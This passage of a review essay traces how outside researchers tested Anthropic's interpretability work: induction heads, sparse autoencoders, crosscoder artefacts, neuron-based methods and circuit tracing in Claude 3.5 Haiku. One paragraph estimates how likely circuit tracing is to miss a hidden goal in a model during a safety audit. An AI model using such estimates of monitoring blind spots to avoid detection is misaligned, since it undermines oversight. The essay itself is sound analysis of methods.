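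The commentators could not reject a paper or require another experiment, but most of them reran experiments themselves, which referees rarely do, and anyone can read what they found. For *Toy Models*, I think invited comments were probably a better check than an ordinary conference review. For the induction heads paper, an anonymous referee who insisted on a test of few-shot learning would have been more useful. Anthropic invited comments again in 2026 for its paper on a global workspace in language models.

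### Later tests on open models

Suppose a prompt lists words with their opposites, "hot: cold, tall: short", and ends with "up:". The answer, "down", isn't in the prompt, so a head that only copies can't produce it. Olsson and colleagues had suggested that induction heads in large models match and copy more loosely, which could let them handle such tasks.

Other researchers later found a different candidate, function vector (FV) heads, whose output represents the task itself. To find them, they average a head's output over many prompts for one task, such as giving opposites. They then insert that average while the model processes a prompt with shuffled example answers. If the correct answer becomes more likely, the head carries information about the task.

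In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two types in 12 open models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2. They tested each model on 19 tasks, with 100 prompts per task. Each prompt contained ten worked examples followed by a question. They disabled 1% to 20% of the heads by replacing each head's output with its average.

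Removing FV heads did more damage than removing induction heads, but removing induction heads still did more damage than removing heads at random. The comparison with random heads was misleading because FV heads and induction heads behave somewhat alike. In seven of the 12 models, no head ranked in the top 2% for both, but in most models the top FV heads scored higher on the induction test than about 90% of all heads. Removing many induction heads therefore also removed some heads that functioned as FV heads.

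Yin and Steinhardt repeated the experiment, but kept the top FV heads when removing induction heads and kept the top induction heads when removing FV heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now lowered accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. Removing FV heads still caused a large drop, and the difference grew with model size. The two types mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

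The result changed when they used Anthropic's measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, on 10,000 texts. In models above about 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more damage than removing FV heads, though this gap shrank as models grew. The 2022 paper's main weakness was its assumption that the two meanings of in-context learning go together, which these results contradict.

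Yin and Steinhardt's replication used open models, so it can't show that Anthropic mismeasured anything. They also understate the earlier work's scope by describing it as a study of models with one to three layers, when its largest model had 40. Disabling heads in a finished model doesn't show what the model needed during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, which is also when few-shot accuracy began to rise. FV heads appeared around step 16,000, and many of them had started out as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction heads are a stepping stone to FV heads.

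*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same division in three more models. FV heads mattered more for few-shot tasks, and induction heads mattered more for the difference in loss.

Induction heads matter most when the task is to spot repetition. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers disabled all the induction heads in three models that were predicting artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then did no better than chance, and the one with 3 billion did much worse. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference.

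Induction heads are only part of the explanation, even for copying. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) covers eight small open models and confirms that the top induction head contributes to copying, but the MLP in the same layer contributes at least about as much. In the smallest Pythia model, disabling the head lowered the copying score by 1.41, and disabling the MLP lowered it by 2.16. In Llama-3.1-8B, disabling three induction heads improved performance on some simple repetition tasks, according to *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025).

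The discovery of induction heads has held up well, as has the claim that they help models use repeated text and predict later tokens. The claim that they account for most in-context learning in large models has not held up for few-shot learning. It remains unproven for the broader measure of in-context learning, because Yin and Steinhardt showed only that induction heads matter more than FV heads.

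Peer review did not settle any sooner whether induction heads are critical for in-context learning. *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*, which passed peer review in 2024, still describes them as possibly critical. Informal contact between researchers may have helped more. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues thanked Jacob Steinhardt for detailed correspondence. Neel Nanda, a core contributor to their paper, later gave Yin and Steinhardt feedback on theirs.

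### Whether the original page records the change

In July 2026, the main text of the page by Olsson and colleagues still presented the hypothesis in its original words and did not mention the later tests. In December 2025, the site's index described the paper only by its original hypothesis. Anthropic did not need to retract anything, since Olsson and colleagues had called their evidence preliminary, and journals don't usually annotate old papers when new results come out either. But after *Toy Models* came out, Anthropic added a link to Redwood's finished study and comments on work from the following year to that paper's page. Those additions mostly confirmed or extended *Toy Models*, whereas Yin and Steinhardt's result would have qualified the induction heads paper.

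By late September 2022, the induction-heads paper's change log had one entry, a correction that seems to be mistaken. The paper had described an induction head as attending to tokens "preceded by the current token". That was right, because in the sequence A B … A the head attends to B, which comes after the first A. The correction changed "preceded by" to "followed by", which would mean the token before the first A. The next sentence in the paper describes the behaviour correctly, so the error will have misled few readers.

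Another slip was still in the paper in July 2026. Its table places the head that matches "July bird" with similar lines in layer 8 of the 13-billion-parameter model, but the text places it in layer 26. Only someone with access to the model can tell which is right.

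## Features in Claude 3 Sonnet (2024): outside tests of sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

Researchers testing a claim about an attention head know where to look because the head is a built-in part of the model, but most concepts don't correspond to a built-in part. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic reported that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could find these concepts, first in a tiny language model and then in Claude 3 Sonnet, which it was selling at the time. Nobody outside the company could examine the Claude features, but Anthropic had published the method, and outsiders have spent three years testing it on open-weight models.

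### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons were hard to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They attribute this to superposition, the subject of Anthropic's *Toy Models* paper. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, called a direction. The directions overlap slightly, which does little harm as long as only a few concepts are present at once.

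An SAE tries to recover these directions. It takes a vector of activations, *x*, and calculates a strength *f*ᵢ(*x*) for each feature, which is zero if the feature is inactive and never negative. It then rebuilds the vector by adding up the features' directions *d*ᵢ, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant *b*:

*x̂* = *b* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ

Training adjusts the SAE to make the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over billions of activations:

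‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) ‖*d*ᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows in proportion to how much each active feature contributes, and λ sets the penalty's weight. An SAE has more features than the activations have dimensions, so without the penalty it could reconstruct *x* perfectly from an arbitrary mixture of meaningless features.

The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate the strength of its features. This effect, known as shrinkage, later produced false findings. Suppose that a concept contributes 1 unit to *x*, along a direction that no other feature uses, and that λ is 0.5. If the SAE assigns the feature *u* units, the loss is (1 − *u*)² + 0.5*u*, which is lowest when *u* is 0.75, so the SAE leaves out a quarter of the concept's contribution.

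### What Anthropic reported and what it kept back

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer model with 512 neurons. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 features, and the researchers concentrated on one with 4,096. One of the researchers rated features and neurons on a 14-point scale without knowing which was which. The median feature scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron. Anthropic put examples for every feature from 90 SAEs online. Because the model was small and its training text was public, outsiders could also train their own version.

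In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three SAEs on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In the largest, 65% of the features were "dead", meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million live features. In all three, an average of fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

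The researchers tested the features' meaning in two ways. First, they picked four features with straightforward meanings and had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 passages for each feature matched its label. The strongest activations nearly always matched, and weaker ones were less specific. Second, they used features to steer the model. When they set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its usual maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

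The best example in "Scaling Monosemanticity" is a feature for errors in code. It responded to bugs in Python, C and Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in ordinary English. Turning it up made the model report an error in correct code, and turning it down made the model predict what faulty code would have produced without the bug. The paper also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons to show that the method worked beyond hand-picked cases. Claude 3 Opus again did the rating, and the features were significantly more interpretable on average.

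Some features concerned deception, power-seeking and biological weapons. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into these, since a model can represent the concept of lying without lying itself. They also said their list of features was far from complete. Claude could name every London borough, but they found features for only about 60% of them. In Anthropic's July 2024 update, Olah noted that Claude also had information about small coffee shops in San Francisco, and guessed from this that it had at least a hundred times more features than the sparse autoencoder had found. Templeton and colleagues thought that finding them all with current methods would take more computing power than training Claude had taken.

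Anthropic did not release the SAEs or Claude's weights. Templeton and colleagues also left out the model's size and the units on some plots, citing safety and competitive reasons. Readers could browse examples of features online, and for about a day Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude with the bridge feature turned up. This showed that steering worked, but users could not choose another feature or see how often steering failed.

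### Replications on open models

A separate team, Cunningham and colleagues, reached much the same result as Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* and published it almost three weeks earlier. They posted *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, which studied open Pythia models, in September 2023, and it passed peer review the next year. The two teams were in contact, since Adam Jermyn of Anthropic commented on an early version, but they used different code and different models. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that the method finds interpretable features.

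Neel Nanda published an open replication of *Towards Monosemanticity* within three weeks. Many of the features made sense, but a large group of rarely active ones pointed in almost the same direction and had no obvious meaning. In June 2024, OpenAI described an SAE with 16 million features for GPT-4, another proprietary model, and released code and SAEs for the much smaller GPT-2. That August, Google DeepMind released more than 400 SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models, which let people study features without paying to train an SAE.

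In January 2026, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt published the closest outside attempt to repeat *Scaling Monosemanticity*, titled *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. They used Llama 3.1 8B and a public set of SAEs with about 32,000 features per layer. They assumed that different models develop similar features, since otherwise a test on Llama would provide little evidence about Claude.

Ronge and colleagues reproduced the basic results. A coffee feature in layer 18 responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and more strongly when the sentence was more relevant to coffee. When they amplified the feature and prompted the model with "My favorite drink is", the model wrote about coffee instead of margaritas.

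Other features did not match their labels. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", also responded to "coffin", and when the researchers suppressed it, the model wrote about lowering a casket. Another was supposed to represent exposure to hazards or influential experiences, but responded just as readily to camera exposure. Steering worked best in the middle layers. It tended to make the output chaotic in early layers and had little effect in late ones. The right strength also varied by feature.

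Some of these failures may not come from the SAE itself. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the labels, and the coffin feature seems to detect the letters "coff" consistently but to be mislabeled. The SAEs were also about a thousand times smaller than Anthropic's largest, so they probably found coarser features. Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand, as Anthropic had. They argued that this was fair because a method for safety-critical uses should not have failures that are so easy to find. That seems right to me as far as safety goes, but readers can't estimate from hand-picked examples how common such failures are.

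### Stephen Casper's ten predictions

Shortly before *Scaling Monosemanticity* came out, Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next sparse autoencoder paper would achieve, each with a probability *p*. Casper gave the paper 1 − *p* points for each thing it did and subtracted *p* points for each thing it didn't, so a paper that met his expectations would score around zero.

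The paper scored −0.74. It gained 0.26 points for doing the three things Casper had thought most likely: showing features that looked meaningful (99%), editing the model's behaviour in chosen demonstrations (95%), and giving a hand-picked example of a useful kind of task (80%). It did none of the other seven, which subtracted a full point. These included using an SAE to detect anomalies and beating a standard method of fine-tuning (further training) a model.

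Casper complained that Anthropic had shown attractive examples without showing that SAEs were better than existing tools at anything people needed to do. He did not claim that the results were false. He also worried that publicity for work like this could make a company seem safer than it was.

Templeton and colleagues had largely conceded the point about existing tools, writing that they had not rigorously compared their features with other ways of steering. In a small comparison, they calculated steering directions without an SAE, using the same few examples they had used to identify each feature. Most of these directions did not change the model's behaviour as intended. But the method normally uses many examples, so this was a hard test for it, as they acknowledged.

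### Features in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain responses to human emotion because they had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability has the same problem, because several of its methods, including sparse autoencoders, can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

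In an experiment from January 2025, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models before and after replacing the models' weights with random numbers, and had an automated system rate how interpretable the features were. The scores were similar. A likely reason is that text contains many concepts that each appear rarely, and a random network preserves some of this structure. A feature that responds to coffee may therefore show only that the text mentions coffee.

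This undermines average scores more than it undermines Anthropic's best examples. The researchers themselves found that some features in trained models clearly came from learning. A random network seems unlikely to produce the code-error feature, or another feature Templeton and colleagues found that responded to any function that performed addition, even one that did so by calling a second function. But Templeton and colleagues' evidence that features in general are interpretable came from average scores, and they did not report the same scores for an untrained copy of Claude.

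In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov and colleagues left the model unchanged and weakened the SAE instead, for example by keeping its directions random. The weakened SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On artificial data with known features, ordinary SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the true features. This makes the 65% of variance that Templeton and colleagues reported explaining much less reassuring.

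### Whether SAEs find the model's own concepts

Templeton and colleagues noticed that larger SAEs divided concepts more finely. Their smallest SAE had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven. One might hope that a large enough SAE would eventually reach the units the model uses.

Leask and colleagues tested this in a peer-reviewed 2025 paper, using SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma 2. They moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed something, while others only duplicated what it already had. They then trained a second SAE on the directions of the first SAE's features. It described each of the 49,152 features as a combination of about four more basic ones, drawn from a set of 2,304, and accounted for about 55% of the variance in the directions. For example, a feature for Einstein broke down into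 being a scientist, being famous and being linked to Germany.

Small SAEs miss concepts, and the features of large ones can combine several concepts. Leask and colleagues concluded that no size of SAE gives the correct list of features. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really made of features or whether features are just a convenient description. But that caution is easily lost in a statement such as "Claude has a feature for deception", and readers cannot tell whether an SAE of another size would have found the same feature.

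### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The team compared them with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples and reads the activations directly. The probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompts not seen in training. A classifier using one SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. Classifiers using more features fitted the training examples but did worse than the probe on new kinds of prompts. Training the SAEs on conversations closed about half of this gap.

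The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority. It had invested heavily in SAEs and released hundreds of them, so it had good reason to hope for a better result, and that makes the reported result more convincing. The team also published the result itself, in an informal post without peer review.

The task favoured probes, because the team already knew what it wanted to detect and had labelled examples. Templeton and colleagues had argued that the advantage of SAEs is finding concepts nobody thought to look for, which DeepMind's test did not measure. Anthropic had reached a more encouraging conclusion about a similar task, classifying harmful text, in a preliminary note in October 2024. The conclusions may differ because of the models, the data or the way each team built its classifiers. DeepMind's comparison is easier for outsiders to repeat, because it used open models.

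### The crosscoder correction

The clearest correction in this line of research concerns the crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that Anthropic introduced in October 2024 in a note its index describes as preliminary. A crosscoder can read the activations of two models at once, such as a chat model and the base model it was made from. Each feature has a single strength on a given text but two directions, one for each model. If a feature's direction is long in the chat model and has almost no length in the base model, the chat model seems to have gained a new concept during fine-tuning. A reliable list of such features would be useful for safety because it would show what fine-tuning had changed.

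The crosscoder minimises the reconstruction error for both models plus a sparsity penalty, which depends on the lengths of both directions:

‖*x*ᴬ − *x̂*ᴬ‖² + ‖*x*ᴮ − *x̂*ᴮ‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ (‖*d*ᵢᴬ‖ + ‖*d*ᵢᴮ‖)

Within days, Connor Kissane and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Like Anthropic, they found one large group of shared features and two small groups that each seemed to belong to only one model. By the usual standard, this was a successful replication on an open model.

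In April 2025, Minder and colleagues showed that the penalty can make a shared feature look unique to one model. Suppose a concept contributes 1 unit to the chat model's activations and 0.2 units to the base model's, and λ is 0.5 as before. In the chat model, shrinkage reduces the 1 to 0.75. In the base model, fully representing the concept would add a penalty of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, while ignoring it adds an error of only 0.2² = 0.04. Representing it partly is also worse than ignoring it, so the crosscoder sets the base model's direction to zero.

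| | Chat model | Base model | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| True contribution of the concept | 1 | 0.2 | Both models use it |
| Learned with the sparsity penalty | 0.75 | 0 | Only the chat model uses it |
| Learned without a penalty on size | 1 | 0.2 | Both models use it |

The penalty can also split a concept in two. If a concept contributes 1 unit to each model, a single shared feature has a penalty of 0.5 × (1 + 1) = 1. Two separate features, one for each model, have a total penalty of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared feature, and the crosscoder may represent one shared concept as two features that each seem unique to one model.

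Minder and colleagues tested which features were really unique by keeping each feature's strengths fixed and calculating the multiple of its direction that best fitted each model's activations. For the concept in the table, the multiples would be 1 and 0.2, showing the mistake. On the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the original method found about 3,200 features that seemed unique to the chat model, but many failed this test.

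They replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations in each batch of text and sets the rest to zero. The crosscoder then has only the reconstruction error to minimise, so nothing pushes a small contribution to zero once its feature is active. A shared feature also takes up one place in the quota instead of the two that separate features would need. With this rule, fewer than 200 features seemed unique to the chat model. Several were plausibly connected to chat training, such as features for refusing a request or recognising false information in a question.

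Anthropic had already changed its own training objective by then. In a preliminary note from February 2025, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reported that features unique to one model tended to be active too often and to mix several meanings. They thought this happened because a shared feature reduces the error in both models, so a feature that helps with only one has to be active very often to compete. They therefore reserved some features as shared, forced each of these to have the same direction in both models, and applied only about 10% to 20% of the normal penalty to them. This made the unique features easier to interpret. But the full penalty still applied to the other features, so the change did not remove the error in the table.

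Company-hosted research worked fairly well here. Anthropic published an idea early, labelled it preliminary and gave the exact objective. Outsiders found the fault in six months, and their paper later appeared at NeurIPS. They didn't need access to Claude because the fault was in the mathematics. The first replication, by Kissane and colleagues, missed the fault because it used the same objective and so reproduced the artefact. Minder and colleagues showed that the method creates false differences, but only Anthropic can check which of the differences it found in Claude were false.

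### How a 2026 review treats company reports

Much of the early work on superposition appeared on Anthropic's website, so anyone reviewing the field has to decide how to treat it. In their September 2026 review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues include what they call "institutional research reports" alongside journal articles, conference papers and preprints, and apply the same criteria to all of them. But when a result comes from a research report, they name its authors or title in the text so that readers can tell where it came from.

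They grade claims by the type of evidence, not by where it was published. Their scale has six levels, from the claim that a feature is present in the activations to the claim that it helps explain what the network computes. Claims near the top require an intervention, such as steering, and a measurement of how it changes the model's behaviour.

By this standard, the code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet has fairly strong support, because Templeton and colleagues steered it in both directions and the output changed as they expected. Most of the other 12 million features have much weaker support, since nobody has reported steering them. I think this is a better way to sort the evidence than by whether it was peer reviewed. But under this standard, identical steering experiments on Claude and Llama support equally strong claims, even though outsiders can repeat only the one on Llama.

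### The return to individual neurons

The case for SAEs rested on the belief that neurons were too confusing to study directly. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this belief was mostly wrong. Cammarata helped draft Distill's hiatus notice and now works at Goodfire, the interpretability company that hosts the essay.

Cammarata treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata called these audits preliminary and said the numbers depend on how many weak activations are included and how a single job is defined. Cammarata put a number back in because early reviewers had felt lost without one.

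The essay also revisits the evidence that first persuaded the field. In 2019, Olah and Cammarata found a circuit in an image model in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. They published it in Distill as an example of superposition. Cammarata now says that it was the only such circuit they ever saw, and that no neuron in a later layer reads the combination of neurons that supposedly represented the car. If that is right, publication in a journal did not prevent one misread example from influencing years of research.

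Many researchers were enthusiastic, but not all. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models.

In November, Goodfire published a more technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Curt Tigges had also worked on the paper by Leask and colleagues. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero on each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using the description, another model could tell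 text that activated the neuron from random text 95% of the time.

That 95% is less impressive than it looks, because random text is an easy comparison. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, a description as vague as "American places" would pass most of the time. In a harder test, the model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated activations back into the network repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

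Because the weights are public, outsiders could respond within weeks. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has many more neurons. Goodfire had also left one group of neurons, the expert that is always switched on, out of its count. With that group included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%.

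The post's results don't fully support its title. A model can need many neurons even if each one has a clear meaning, so these measurements don't contradict Cammarata's 90% figure. But they show that explaining a large model's behaviour on a single word could require examining hundreds of thousands of neurons. inneratom-ai has announced a separate test of the 90% figure.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reported similar conclusions on 23 November in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as at what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to questions about password-cracking software and to questions about the Gospels. These topics seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, for John the Ripper and for John the evangelist.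 In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

This does not simply contradict Anthropic's earlier claims. Bricken and colleagues judged neurons in a one-layer model by the text that activated them, and on that test the "John" neuron would still seem to respond to unrelated things. Templeton and colleagues compared the features of their smallest SAE with Claude's neurons and found that 82% had no neuron with a correlation above 0.3. The other 18%, or nearly 190,000 features if their sample was typical, did have one. The team also checked a random set of the best-matching neurons by hand and saw almost no resemblance in meaning to the features. Nobody has reported whether looking at what Claude's neurons add to the output would reveal a resemblance.

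In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on the kind of practical task that Casper had asked for. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as SAE features had been in DeepMind's tests. But neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, without needing any training.

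Neither Goodfire nor Anthropic submitted this work for peer review before releasing it, but outsiders are in a much better position to check it than they were in 2024. Shone and Dunlap tested their neurons in open-weight models, as Goodfire did, so anyone with enough computing power can truly reproduce the experiments on the same weights, which was never possible for the features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Outsiders still can't do this for the commercial models that most people use. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised Goodfire's work but regretted that "we have no idea" whether it applies to models whose designs are secret. Anthropic could find out whether it applies to Claude by using the methods its researchers have just published.

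## Circuit tracing in Claude 3.5 Haiku (2025): releasing tools so that others can repeat the work

A list of features shows which concepts a model represents, but not how the model gets from one to the next. Anthropic published two papers on these steps in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described a method for following a model's computation on a single prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used the method in ten case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. Outsiders could not examine Haiku's weights, but two months after the papers Anthropic released free software that applies the method to open-weight models.

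### How circuit tracing works

In the simplest case study, Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. The answer is the same either way, so the researchers had to look inside the model.

They started by training a cross-layer transcoder. An SAE reconstructs the same activations that it reads, but a transcoder uses its features to predict what comes out of an MLP from what goes in, so it imitates a step of the computation. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP output of that layer and every later one. For the third layer, the prediction is

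*ŷ*₃ = *W*₁₃*a*₁ + *W*₂₃*a*₂ + *W*₃₃*a*₃

where *a*₁ lists the strengths of the features in layer 1, and the matrix *W*₁₃ converts them into a contribution to layer 3. Training minimises the prediction error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty:

Σₗ ‖*ŷ*ₗ − *y*ₗ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(*c* ‖*d*ᵢ‖ *f*ᵢ)

Here *f*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i*, *d*ᵢ combines all its output directions, and *c* is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty barely grows once a feature is strongly active. This should reduce the shrinkage that affected earlier SAEs. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, and an average of 235 were active on each token.

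Substituting these features for the MLPs produces a replacement model. Its errors build up from layer to layer, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as "error nodes", and copy Haiku's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. These corrections guarantee that the model gives exactly the same output as Haiku, so the match is not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

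The researchers then draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the possible next words. The weight of an arrow is the strength of the feature it starts from, multiplied by the connection between the two nodes. The weights of the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. For example, if a "say Austin" feature receives 2 units from Texas features, 1.5 from features that promote naming a capital, and 0.5 directly from Dallas features, half of its input comes through the Texas features.

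Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph, keeping the nodes with the most influence on the output. They make all the weights positive and scale them so that the arrows into each node sum to 1. If *A* is the resulting matrix, *A*² gives the influence along paths of two arrows, *A*³ along paths of three, and so on. The total influence is

*A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

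Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. The researchers then label the remaining features, mostly by reading texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand. Their Texas group, for example, includes a feature for Texan law and government. The finished graph for the Dallas prompt shows one path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin.

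This graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers changed the strength of features in Haiku itself. Haiku normally gives "Austin" a probability of 98%. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the most likely answers were two other state capitals, "Albany" (34%) and "Sacramento" (33%). When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the probability of "Sacramento" rose to 97%. Features for China and the Byzantine Empire produced "Beijing" and "Constantinople", though the researchers had to amplify these features four times as much as the California ones.

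These swaps are strong evidence that Haiku uses a representation of the state to choose the capital on this prompt. The effects on other features are weaker evidence, because the technique holds some layers at their altered values, so certain effects have to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore gave most weight to changes in Haiku's answers. For many tests, they also tried several layers and used the one where the intervention had the largest effect.

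### What the method misses

The transcoder's reconstruction error on Haiku was 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues also tested an uncorrected replacement model for a smaller, 18-layer model, and the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. They used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases did not inflate the figure.

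The researchers also disturbed features and compared how the corrected replacement model and the original responded. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (identical directions would score 1). The differences grew substantially over later layers. A graph therefore describes a feature's immediate effects more reliably than a long chain of effects.

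Because the method copies the attention patterns, it can't explain why a model attends to a particular earlier word. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Completing this prompt is a typical task for an induction head, but the graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" made "Sally" more likely as the next word, so here the method explains less than Anthropic's 2021 work did. The method also failed to show how Haiku chose 1945 in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War.

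In other cases the errors hide the computation. When Haiku refused a malware request with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why it refused. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although a model's answer may depend on one feature having switched another off.

Labelling features is difficult too. Even for addition, where the researchers could check a feature against every pair of two-digit numbers, they found they had mislabelled some. They had labelled one feature as detecting sums ending in 5, but it detected a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They expected to make worse mistakes with features for something as vague as refusal.

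### How to read a one-in-four success rate

In their paper's introduction, Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They added there that the rate was hard to quantify and that the published examples were successes and "undoubtedly a biased sample". Few interpretability papers include any indication of how many attempts failed, though this estimate is the team's impression and not a count against a fixed standard.

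A reader who overlooks the success rate of one in four sees ten case studies in which the method worked, and may expect it to work on the next prompt too. At that rate, ten successes would take about forty attempts, and the chance of succeeding on three new prompts in a row would be 0.25³, or less than 2%.

The method also fails more often on some kinds of computation than on others, which can mislead readers about Haiku as well as about the method. Suppose the team tried 400 prompts, and Haiku answered half of them through chains of features and half mainly through attention. If the method could trace 45% of the first kind and 5% of the second, the team would succeed on 90 and 10 prompts respectively, a quarter of the total. Nine-tenths of the successes would show chains of features, even though Haiku works that way only half the time, and publishing more successes would not correct this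 impression.

The success rate matters even more if a company uses the method to look for dangerous behaviour. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden goal, and the method would reveal such a goal a quarter of the time and never raise a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance of a hidden goal falls only to 0.075 / 0.975, or about 8%. Lindsey and colleagues likewise warned against exaggerating the method's readiness for safety audits, because it could easily miss the computation that matters.

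Even the successful case studies can be easy to overstate. In one of the best known, features for "rabbit" became active before Haiku began a line of verse ending in that word. When the researchers suppressed those features, Haiku ended the line with "habit" instead. This is good evidence of planning, but the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed the others or Haiku doesn't always plan.

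### The open tools and the graphs on Neuronpedia

The March papers came with advice on training transcoders, details of the pruning method and the code for displaying graphs. Anthropic released a full software library, circuit-tracer, on 29 May (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it in Anthropic's fellowship programme, mentored by Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey. The library first supported Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For Gemma, it used transcoders that Google DeepMind had already trained, which saved users most of the cost.

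People can also use the method without installing anything. Decode Research added a page to its interpretability website, Neuronpedia, where visitors type in a prompt and receive a graph within seconds. Users had made almost 5,000 graphs by mid-June (Lin 2025, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*). The site also displays Anthropic's own graphs of Haiku. Visitors can inspect these and judge whether the labels fit, but they can't trace a new prompt through Haiku.

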